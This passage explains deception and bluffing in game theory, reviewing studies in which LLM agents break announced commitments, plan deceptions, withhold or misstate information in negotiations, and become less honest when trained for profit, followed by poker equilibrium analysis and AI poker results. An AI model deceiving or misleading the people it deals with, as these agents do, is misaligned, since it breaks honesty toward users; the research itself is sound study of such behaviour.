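For example, GPT-5.2 broke its word in 29.2% of observations in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In 1.3% the announcement had also differed from the plan, and in 27.9% it had matched, so the premeditation rate was 1.3 / 29.2, or about 4%. (If an agent plans to catch three fish, announces two and catches five, the formula counts this as premeditated, although the accompanying text says such cases should not count. The problem cannot arise in games with only two actions.)

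The next table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model, with the premeditation rate in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
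| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% (none broken) | 25% (75%) |

The rates range from 0% for Claude in the Weakest Link to 98.6% for Llama in El Farol. No model was honest or dishonest in every game, so a model's rate in one game is weak evidence of its rate in another. About four fifths of broken announcements were premeditated by this measure, though in four cells of the table most were not.

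### Equally false announcements, opposite conduct

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their word almost equally often while behaving in opposite ways. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the person eating it and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. When five diners split the bill equally, switching from cheap to expensive adds 5 to your enjoyment and only 6/5 = 1.2 to your share of the bill, so you gain 3.8 whatever the others order. But if everyone orders the expensive dish, each diner gets 10 − 8 = 2, which is less than the 5 − 2 = 3 each would get if everyone ordered the cheap one.

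The GPT-5.2 agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one and got 2.00 each. This is a familiar kind of false promise, but it fooled none of them. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and averaged 2.99. They behaved similarly in El Farol, where almost all of them announced that they were going to the bar and then stayed at home.

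The Llama agents got no obvious benefit from their announcements, and the false ones seem to have made them distrust one another. In the Diner's Dilemma, their average trust was 1.07 on a scale from 1 to 5, although they were cooperating almost perfectly. These groups reached the best outcome in the game despite their broken promises, so judging them by those promises alone would be misleading.

Agents also broke their word less often over time, but they did not always cooperate more. In the Diner's Dilemma, all the Claude agents broke their word in the first round and only 6% did in the second. Their payoffs stayed at 2 because they kept ordering the expensive dish, though most no longer claimed they would do otherwise. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises fell from 97% to 5% over the ten rounds as its contributions fell to almost nothing. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%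 while its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50 if everyone contributed everything.

### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also placed one or two agents of one model among agents of another. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents had an average payoff of 0.82, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and the others averaged 2.62. Ordering the cheap dish when the other four order the expensive one gives a payoff of −1.8 instead of 2, so these averages imply that the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish about 31% of the time in the first group and 52% in the second. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten.

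The proposed explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which is consistent with this explanation.

Other results are harder to reconcile with it. In all-Llama groups, the agents ordered the cheap dish after hearing one another announce the expensive one, so they can hardly have been following the announcements. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the gap reversed, and the Llama agents finished 2.85 ahead. A model's results against copies of itself do not predict how it will do among other models, but the reason may differ between mixtures.

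### Does asking for a plan create premeditation?

The two studies' findings seem to conflict. In the April study, most broken announcements came with little sign of awareness, while in the July study most were in the plan from the start. This is partly because the studies measured different things. The July study counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent wrote down one action as its plan and announced another, even if it didn't describe this as deceptive or show any sign of noticing the mismatch.

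The July prompt may also have encouraged the behaviour. Agents read that their plans were private, then answered separate questions about what they would do and what they would say. A model might not have separated the two without being asked to. The agents also saw their plans again before they spoke and before they acted, which made the plans easy to carry out.

In a further experiment, reported by Shi, Zhang and colleagues in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, agents based on GPT-5.4 gathered resources in a simulated settlement. They had goals set out as a story, could write whatever they liked, and received no prompt that mentioned deception or strategy. Deception still appeared in 29% of messages among agents with fully aligned goals and 22% among competing agents. This time, whether it was premeditated depended on the agents' goals. Impulsive rounds outnumbered premeditated ones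 by more than four to one among the aligned agents, and the ratio was almost exactly reversed among competitors.

In 61% to 93% of the rounds with premeditated deception, the agents withheld information without sending any deceptive messages. The earlier games did not allow this because every agent had to announce something. The overwhelming premeditation in July therefore seems to be partly a result of the procedure, although the comparison is imperfect because both the model and the setting changed. Counting false statements would also miss much of the planned deception by agents that can stay silent.

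An agent can also break a promise without changing its mind or meaning to deceive. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent's deployment makes impossible to keep. An agent might promise to check something again next week when nothing will run it after the conversation ends. Comparing the agent's plan with its announcement would not reveal that the promise was empty from the start.

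### Free messages and steadier play

Even messages that nobody enforces can change what agents do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message before every round. Agents switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

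Much of the improvement came from reducing odd switching between actions. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen 2.5 agents switched in every round, even in a game where one action is always better. The messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite 3.3, but by only 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may not have this problem even without messages.

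Steadier play isn't necessarily honest, since an agent that defects in every round is also steady. But messages also raised the share of rounds in which both agents chose the cooperative action, by 26 to 30 percentage points in each game. One of the games was a stag hunt with the feature Aumann objected to, since a player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and only 1 otherwise. Messages still helped these models coordinate, but the pairs met repeatedly, which gave them a chance to learn whether the messages were reliable.

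### Claims that a listener can partly check

Many real statements fall between cheap talk and proof. An employer can check an applicant's degree but not their enthusiasm. If checking is free and complete, theory predicts that people cannot hide unfavourable information for long by staying silent. For example, sellers of the best cars will prove their quality, so buyers will expect less of the other cars. The best of the remaining sellers then has a reason to prove quality too, and this continues until only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain by doing so. Economists call this process unravelling. It can stop early if checking is expensive or evidence is sometimes unavailable, because sellers may then be silent for reasons other than poor quality.

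In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested five models in a game of this kind, with stories about job applications, insurance claims and used cars. A sender knew 12 or 24 facts and chose which to state and whether to state them truthfully, with a small penalty for each statement. Half of the facts were checkable, but the receiver could check only a few of them before estimating all the facts. A false claim that a check exposed carried a heavy penalty.

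The best senders were generally poor receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking persuaded well by inventing and exaggerating, but it was one of the weakest judges of others' claims. Gemini 3 Flash was the reverse. In the larger game, receivers caught Kimi's inventions more often and its advantage shrank. Lying brought only modest rewards overall. GPT-4.1 mini made essentially no false claims and averaged 0.46 as a sender, compared with 0.52 for the best two.

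Receivers could have punished silence more. In the smaller game, they estimated that the facts a sender left out were only slightly below average. Unravelling depends on receivers assuming the worst about omitted facts, and because they didn't, senders could safely leave out unflattering ones.

To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues reran the game with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. With no checks and no cost for making claims, the sender invented and exaggerated far more, and the receiver's estimates were least accurate. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped inventing things and relied on leaving things out. The test covered only one pair of models, but the shift from lies to omissions matches what the agents in the simulated settlement did.

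### Haggling

Buyers and sellers have directly opposed interests over the price, so a buyer should disregard a seller's claim about costs unless the buyer can check it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this in *Used Car Salesbots?* by having five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle over groceries. The seller had a lowest price it would accept and the buyer had a highest price it would pay, and these limits always left room for a deal. In some trials, one agent knew both limits while the other knew only the range from which its opponent's limit came.

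Informed agents were consistently misleading. They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness), where 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone. In one trial, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a minimum price of $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting. GPT-5.2 gave these scores, although it was also one of the models tested.

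The agents who did not know how much there was to win got the better deals, taking between 58% and 70% of the available gain. In theory, the informed side should do better, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that informed agents conceded toward their uninformed opponents' ambitious opening offers. The rules may have contributed, because one standard prediction assumes that the informed player can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. Here, both agents named prices at the same time for up to six rounds and traded at the midpoint once their offers crossed.

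Off-the-shelf models were dishonest without profiting from it. But when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise their bargaining profits, the agents got better deals and became less honest. Training both sides together produced aggressive bargaining that favoured sellers and reduced the total gains from trade.

A misleading claim can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides, as happened in one negotiation with a newer model in *Who Should Know What?* (2026). A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer made three offers above that cost. The last offer, 26, would have left the seller 3.6 better off and the buyer 0.6. But the conversation included a false claim about the seller's cost, the seller held out for more, and neither got anything.

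## How often a rational player bluffs

A poker player who bluffs has to make a bet, and loses it if an opponent matches it to see the cards, whereas a seller who lies about costs usually stakes no money on the lie. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn solved a small version of poker in which both players can bluff at calculated rates. This result ran against the common view, which Kuhn noted, that bluffing is psychological and puts poker beyond the reach of mathematics.

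### Betting with an unbeatable or a worthless hand

Suppose the pot contains P chips, one round of betting is left, and only you know whether your hand is certain to win or certain to lose. You can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot without further betting, or bet b chips. If you bet, your opponent can fold, which leaves you the pot, or call by adding b chips.

You should bet every winning hand, since checking wins only the pot. To find how often you should also bet a losing one, Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, use the indifference principle: each player chooses a frequency that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching between two actions. Let β be the share of your bets that are bluffs. A call wins P + b against a bluff and loses b against a winning hand, so your opponent is indifferent between calling and folding when

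β(P + b) = (1 − β)b, which gives β = b / (P + 2b).

Now let c be the frequency with which your opponent calls. A bluff wins P if the opponent folds and loses b if the opponent calls, so you are indifferent between bluffing and checking a worthless hand when

(1 − c)P = cb, which gives c = P / (P + b).

When a rational player bets the size of the pot, a third of those bets are bluffs, and a rational opponent calls half the time. When the bet is twice the pot, two fifths are bluffs, and the opponent calls a third of the time.

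The first condition explains why you bluff at all, which is to get your winning hands called. If fewer than a third of your pot-sized bets were bluffs, your opponent would do best to fold every time, and your winning hands would earn only the pot. The second condition explains how a bluff can break even. Your opponent folds half the time because you might have the winning hand.

Suppose the pot and the bet are both 100 chips, and a rational player holds a winning hand 40 times in 100. The player should then bluff with 20 of the 60 worthless hands. The table shows how many chips the player wins on average, treating the chips already in the pot as belonging to no one.

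| | Opponent always folds to a bet | Opponent calls half the time | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| You never bluff | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| You bluff with a third of worthless hands | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| You always bluff | 100 | 60 | 20 |

Against an opponent who calls half the time, bluffs earn nothing on average, because they win 100 as often as they lose 100. The whole 60 comes from the winning hands, half of which now collect an extra 100.

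How often a player should bluff depends on how often they hold a strong hand. In an example from *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, a player who seems to have a 25% chance of holding the winning hand should make a pot-sized bluff with one in six of their losing hands, and the opponent should call the bet half the time. If the player holds the winning hand more than two thirds of the time, they can make a pot-sized bet with every hand, and the opponent should always fold.

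A second round of betting allows many more bluffs. Suppose you hold the winning hand 20 times in 100, and can bet 100 chips now and 300 in the next round, each time the size of the pot. In Ferguson and Ferguson's solution, you make the first bet with all 20 winning hands and 25 worthless ones, so more than half of your opening bets are bluffs. If your opponent calls, you give up on 15 of the bluffs and bet again with the other 10. You win 45 chips on average, compared with 30 if there were only one round. You can bluff this often in the first round because an opponent who calls may then face a larger bet.

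### Balance and exploitation

A player who bluffs at the indifference rate is *balanced*. In the table, a balanced player gets 60 whatever the opponent does. You could therefore announce that you will bluff with one worthless hand in three, and your opponent could not profit from knowing it, as long as you did not reveal which hands.

An opponent who notices that a player never bluffs can fold to every bet and cut the player's average from 60 to 40. *When to Hold Em* (2021) examines whether it makes sense to bluff against a computer that plays perfectly. In this game, if the computer calls exactly half the time whatever the player does, the player averages 60 with or without bluffing. If the computer can learn from the player's behavior, the player needs to bluff to stop it from folding every time.

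The drawback of balance in this game is that it does not take advantage of an opponent's errors. If your opponent calls every bet, you would get 80 by never bluffing, but only 40 if the opponent then switched to folding. Always bluffing earns 100 against someone who always folds, but only 20 once that person starts to call. Departing from balance to exploit an opponent therefore lets the opponent exploit you, and whether it is worthwhile depends on who adapts faster.

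The guarantee of at least 60 depends on the game having only two players, with one losing whatever the other wins. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) analyses a three-player game with four cards. At one pot size, the player who can bluff has the same expected payoff across a range of equilibrium bluffing rates. Bluffing more within that range moves profit from one opponent to the other. Two players could use this to ally against the third, who may lose more without having made a mistake.

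### Kuhn's three-card poker

Kuhn's game uses three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Two players each put one chip in the pot and draw a card. The first player can bet one chip or pass. If the first player bets, the second must call or fold. If the first player passes, the second can bet one chip or pass, and after a bet the first must call or fold. If both pass, the higher card wins the pot.

Nobody should fold a 3 or call with a 1. Betting a 2 gains nothing, because a 3 would call and a 1 would fold. The interesting decisions are whether to bluff with a 1 and whether to call with a 2.

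In equilibrium, the second player bets a 1 after a pass one third of the time, and calls a bet with a 2 one third of the time. With a pot of P = 2 chips and a bet of b = 1, bluffs should make up b/(P + 2b) = 1/4 of bets, or one bluff for every three strong bets. The second player always bets a 3 after a pass, so betting a 1 one third of the time gives this ratio. The overall calling rate should be P/(P + b) = 2/3. When the first player bluffs with a 1, the second player holds a 3 half the time and always calls with it. The other half of the time the second player holds a 2, and calling with one third of these brings the average to two thirds.

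The first player has a range of equally good strategies. The player can bet with a 3 with any probability γ from 0 to 1, but must then bluff with a 1 with probability γ/3, which is at most 1/3. After passing with a 2 and facing a bet, the first player should call with probability 1/3 + γ/3. Passing with a 3, which Kuhn calls underbidding, can lure the second player into betting.

With any of these strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The calculation is easiest if γ is 0, so that the first player always begins by passing. The six possible deals are equally likely.

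| First player's card | Second player's card | After the pass | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Second player passes | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | Second player bets, first folds | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | Second player bluffs a third of the time, first calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | Second player bets, first calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | Second player bluffs a third of the time, first always calls | +4/3 |
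| 3 | 2 | Second player passes | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18. Kuhn thought it plausible that the loss came from having to act first. *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (Krityakierne, Thanatipanonda and Zeilberger, 2024) solves a three-card game in which only one player may bet, and that player gains 1/18. If the first player in Kuhn's game always passes, the second player is in the same position.

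How often players bluff also depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn finds that with a bet of two chips instead of one, neither player needs to bluff and the game is worth zero to both. A two-chip bluff into a pot of two has to succeed at least half the time to break even. But when the second player holds a 1 and the first always passes, half the time the first has a 3 and will call, so even if the first player folded every 2, the bluff would just break even.

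### Why the worst hands bluff

With only three cards, a player has little choice about which hands to bluff with. Émile Borel and von Neumann studied games in which each hand is a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, solve both games by the indifference principle. Each player puts in one chip, and only the first player can bet. If the first player does not bet, they give up the pot in Borel's game, while in von Neumann's the players compare hands. The table shows the strategies the paper recommends for a bet of two chips, the size of the pot.

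| | Borel | von Neumann |
|---|---|---|
| First player bluffs | 1/4 to 1/2 | Below 1/9 |
| First player makes a strong bet | Above 1/2 | Above 7/9 |
| First player does not bet | Below 1/4 | 1/9 to 7/9 |
| Second player calls | Above 1/2 | Above 5/9 |
| First player's average result | −1/4 | +1/9 |

A third of the bets are bluffs in both games, but the hands used for bluffing are quite different. In von Neumann's game, a bluff wins the two chips in the pot 5/9 of the time and loses two the other 4/9, for an average gain of about 0.22. This average is the same for every hand below 5/9, since the opponent calls only with better hands. The value of checking depends on the hand. A hand of 0.5 wins the pot half the time, which is worth 1 chip, so it is too good to bluff with. A hand of 0.05 wins only one time in twenty, which is worth 0.1. A rational player therefore bluffs with the worst hands,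 because checking them is worth the least.

In Borel's game, no hand is worth anything unless its owner bets, so the equilibrium payoff is the same whichever of the weaker hands the first player uses to bluff. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend bluffing with the best of these hands, because they have some chance of winning if the opponent mistakenly calls with a poor hand.

Neither player has to randomize in von Neumann's game, because the deal makes the bluffs unpredictable. This can also work with few cards. In a seven-card version with a pot-sized bet, Krityakierne and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the first player bets with the 1, 6 and 7 and checks with the rest. But Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that von Neumann's solution fails if the first player can choose among many bet sizes. In Norman's solution for that case, the first player bluffs at random with low hands.

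### Bets that do not separate strong hands from weak ones

In Fearon's model of international crises, leaders never bluff, because a resolved leader can send a signal strong enough to be distinguished from an unresolved one. *Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) describes a solution to a game in which the first player can choose any bet size. In that solution, the strongest and weakest hands both make the largest bets. Every bet size comes from exactly two hands, one strong and one weak, so a large bet does not set a strong hand apart.

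The two models make different assumptions about what the strong player wants. A resolved challenger in a border crisis wants the target to recognise its resolve and concede, whereas a poker player with an unbeatable hand wants the opponent to call. If the opponent recognised the hand and folded, the player would win only the money already in the pot, so the player has no reason to pay to signal the hand's strength.

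A bet would be a poor way to prove strength, even for a player who wanted the opponent to fold. A bluffer loses no money on the bet if the bluff works, whereas a sunk cost is lost whatever the opponent does. A bet also cannot make the bluff genuine, as tying one's hands can. If opponents always folded to some size of bet, every player with a worthless hand would bet that amount.

### How often people bluff

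In laboratory experiments, people do not reliably bluff at the equilibrium rate. In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (1997), Rapoport and colleagues had thirty pairs play three small poker games in which only one player had private information. The informed players bluffed less often than equilibrium predicts, and the uninformed players called more often. It makes sense to bluff less against someone who calls too much, but not to keep calling someone who seldom bluffs. A model of gradual learning matched the general trends in bluffing and calling rates better than equilibrium did.

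*Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2013) reports an experiment in which players made the opposite error. It recruited 34 students who played poker online and 42 with no poker experience, and each played up to 200 hands against a fixed opponent. The deck had one ace and three kings. The first player put one chip in the pot and the second put in two. The first could then bet three more or fold, and if the first bet, the second could call with two more or fold. An ace won the pot, and two kings split it. Players should always bet or call with an ace, so the table shows what they did with a king.

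| | Bluffed with a king | Called with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Experienced players | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Inexperienced players | 69.0% | 78.5% |

The novices in Van Essen and Wooders's experiment bluffed most, so inexperience does not explain why Rapoport's players bluffed too little. The wording may have mattered, because Van Essen and Wooders presented their game as poker, while Rapoport's experiment was largely abstract. The games also had different rules.

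If the second player could see the first player's card, the first player would lose a quarter of a chip per hand on average. With the option to bluff, the first player gains an eighth. The experienced players bluffed too often but lost almost nothing by it, because their opponents called at nearly the equilibrium rate, where bluffing and folding earn the same. Even an opponent who responded perfectly, by calling every time, would have cut the first player's average gain only from 0.125 chips to about 0.09. With losses that small, players had little chance to notice that they were bluffing too often.

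The inexperienced players improved, bluffing with 72.5% of their kings in the first hundred hands and 65.3% in the second hundred. The experienced players stayed at about 65.5%. Those who bet aggressively online also did so in the laboratory, which suggests that they brought the habit with them.

Group averages also hide large differences between players. Three of the inexperienced players bluffed with every king, and four called with every king. Four others always bet a king if they had folded the previous one. An opponent who spotted that last pattern should call a bet that came after a fold, because the bet carried no information.

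People can also bluff at the right average rate and still depart from equilibrium. In *Effects of Testosterone Administration on Strategic Gambling in Poker Play*, people who had taken a placebo bluffed with 25.9% of their weaker hands, against an optimum of 25%. They should have bluffed equally often with each of these hands, but their rate depended on the hand. Testosterone barely changed the average, at 25.3%, but made the rate depend more on the hand.

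## How well machines bluff

The strongest poker programs learned to bluff by playing against themselves, and they bluff at close to the equilibrium rate. General language models, whose training text includes poker manuals and forums, play much worse.

### Learning to bluff from regret

Most of these programs build on counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. The regret for an action is a running total of how much more a program would have won by taking that action than by following the strategy it was using. The program updates these totals after each round of practice. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probability proportional to their totals. If no total is positive, it chooses every action with equal probability.

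Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the pot and the bet are both 100 chips, and that the program bets all 40 unbeatable hands in every 100. It has to learn how often to bluff with the 60 worthless hands, while its opponent uses the same method to learn how often to call. Both start at 50%.

In the first round, bluffs win 100 as often as they lose 100, so the program has no regret about bluffing or checking. The opponent faces 30 bluffs and 40 strong bets. Calling all of them would win 30 × 200 − 40 × 100 = 2,000 chips, so its regret for not calling leads it to call every bet in the second round. Each bluff now loses 100, and the program stops bluffing. The opponent is then calling only unbeatable hands, and within two rounds it folds every time. Each bluff the program did not make would then have won 100, so its regret for not bluffing rises until it starts to bluff again.

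| Round | Worthless hands the program bluffs with | Bets the opponent calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 25% |

The strategies keep fluctuating, but in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, their averages approach a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium here is to bluff with a third of the worthless hands and call half of the bets, which are the rates the indifference principle gives.

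Real poker has a huge number of decision points, and the program keeps separate totals for each combination of its own cards and the betting so far. It weights each result by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point. The weighting is called "counterfactual" because it leaves out how likely the program's own strategy is to go there. If the program's own choices counted too, a line of play it had abandoned would carry no weight, and the totals could never show that the line had become profitable again.

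### Programs that beat professionals

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em is far too large to solve this way in full, so the programs of the late 2010s combined regret minimisation with shortcuts. DeepStack re-solved a small part of the game at each decision and used a neural network to estimate what would happen later. In 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 49 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

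Libratus first solved a simplified version of the game, then worked out the details of each hand as it was played. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that this took more than 15 million core-hours. In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading specialists by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. DeepStack won by a larger margin, but Libratus faced stronger opponents in a much longer match.

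In 2019 Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against five professionals at a time and won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. Strong professionals win about 5. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results rather than a theorem.

### Language models at the poker table

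Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested language models against GTO Wizard AI, a newer program of this kind that had beaten Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Each model played 5,000 two-player hands with no tools and no memory of earlier hands. A statistical correction removes much of the luck from the scores, which makes 5,000 hands about as informative as 50,000 uncorrected ones.

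Every model lost. GPT-5.3 lost the least, at 16 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4, but these results are too close together to rank. GPT-4 lost 136, twice what a player would lose by folding to every bet. OpenAI's models had therefore cut their losses by almost 90% in under three years. All of the models tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

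Some of the losses came from misreading the cards rather than from strategy. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a four and a seven, with two more fours on the table, and described its hand as a king and queen that matched nothing on the table.

These scores are a poor measure of whether the models bluff at the right rate. GTO Wizard AI plays an approximate equilibrium strategy and doesn't adapt to its opponent, so, as in the earlier example, a model that never bluffs can win as much as one that bluffs perfectly. The benchmark penalises only actions that lose money against perfect play. Provost and colleagues looked at the frequencies separately and found them badly unbalanced. When its opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only its very best hands and called with almost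 all the others. An opponent that noticed could fold to nearly every re-raise, and GPT-5.3 would then win little with its best cards.

Li and colleagues reduced the losses by giving models expert guidance. In their system, PokerSkill, ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, classifies the situation, and adds only the relevant advice to the prompt. The advice covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand, and includes tables of how often to raise or call before the shared cards appear. The code also rules out actions experts consider unreasonable.

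| | Loss per 100 hands, ordinary prompt | Loss per 100 hands, with PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 |

With PokerSkill's guidance, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 132 to 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and all three models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had. Li and colleagues think the models' knowledge already includes the relevant principles, but that the models often apply the wrong one to a given hand. They may be right, but PokerSkill also supplies betting frequencies, corrects misreadings and removes bad options, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the models already had this knowledge.

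### Beating other models

Language models look much stronger when they play one another. In *Game Arena* (2026), Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues ran a tournament among ten models on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for 900,000 in total, and played every deal twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. The researchers prompted the models to play close to equilibrium unless they saw a weakness to exploit. To help the models find weaknesses, they provided a history of up to 100 hands and revealed both players' cards after each hand, even when someone had folded. This exposed successful bluffs, which usually stay hidden in ordinary poker.

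GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and was the only model to beat every opponent. OpenAI's o3 won 29.7 and Grok 4 won 27.1. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9.

A gain of 46.6 mostly reflects the quality of the opposition, though it is close to DeepStack's margin over professionals. GPT-5 mini accounted for about two thirds of all chips lost in the tournament. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Three of the models also played GTO Wizard AI and ranked in a different order against it.

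| | Against other models | Against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 |

The comparison is rough because the players had twice as many chips in the second test and Grok 4's score there has a wide margin of error. But Grok 4's style fits the pattern. It re-raised 57% of the opening raises it faced, often with very poor cards, while Claude Opus 4.5 re-raised 12%. Re-raising as often as Grok 4 did makes money against opponents that fold too much and loses money against one that calls at the right rate.

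Raising often was not enough to win the tournament. GPT-5 mini opened with a raise on 98% of its hands, more often than any other model, and GPT-5.2 did so on 92%. The difference between first and last place therefore seems to come mostly from how the two models played later in the hand.

### Choosing the odds and playing them

To bluff at the right rate, a player has to choose the right probability and then act on it unpredictably. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested these two steps separately on three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open models that Foster ran locally.

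The first test was a version of matching pennies, in which Row wants the two choices to match and Column wants them to differ. The table shows the dollar prizes for one version, with Row's first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top only half the time, even with the $80 prize. Row's probabilities have to leave Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's prizes don't depend on the 80. Column responds to the large prize by playing Left only one time in eight. In poker, a player's equilibrium bluffing rate is likewise the one that leaves the opponent indifferent.

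With reasoning switched on, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time as Row. In a similar game in an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of people made the same choice. A Column player who expected this could play Right and collect nearly $20 each time, instead of the equilibrium average of $15. In the sample of replies Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action, as did Haiku when it played Column. In one reply, Gemma noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, but picked Top "since I have to pick one."

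In the second test, Foster told each model, outside any game, to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, where following the stated probabilities would have produced about 166. A model that behaved this way in poker could correctly decide to bluff a third of the time and then never bluff.

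The models chose differently when they could see their earlier choices. Gemma, asked to pick a letter with probability one third, picked it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten choices. Independent random choices at that probability would produce about 12 such sequences. An opponent who kept count could often predict the last few choices.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, they used it almost every time, and their errors fell to about the level that perfect mixing would produce in a sample of that size. In matching pennies, they could choose whether to use it. Haiku used it in nearly every decision and Luna in 85% of those where Row's prize was enlarged, and an opponent could not reliably profit from either. Gemini always used the tool when the prizes were symmetric but only 38% of the time when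 Row's top prize was eight times the base amount. An opponent could earn 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against Gemini and the three open models.

Lacking a randomiser matters less in poker than these results suggest, because the cards are already dealt at random. Von Neumann's version of the game showed that a player who always bluffs with certain weak hands and never with others can still be unpredictable, since opponents cannot see the hand. A language model could therefore bluff well without randomising if it chose the right number of hands to bluff with. That is simpler than randomising, but GPT-5.3 re-raised as a bluff with the wrong number of hands.

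Small models also fail it in Kuhn's three-card game, which is played with a jack, a queen and a king. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters play against copies of themselves in eight languages. The table shows how often each model bet when it could have checked, averaged over the languages.

| | Bet with the jack | Bet with the queen | Bet with the king |
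|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.7% | 55.1% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 44.4% | 56.7% | 71.8% |

Betting with the jack is a bluff. A player who bets the king as often as Gemma did should also bet nearly a third of its jacks, but Gemma almost never bet them. An opponent holding the queen could safely fold to all of Gemma's bets. Qwen's average bluffing rate was close to equilibrium, but this may be an accident. The rate ranged from 22.5% in Spanish to 47.4% in Arabic, and Qwen also bet most of its queens, which gains nothing.

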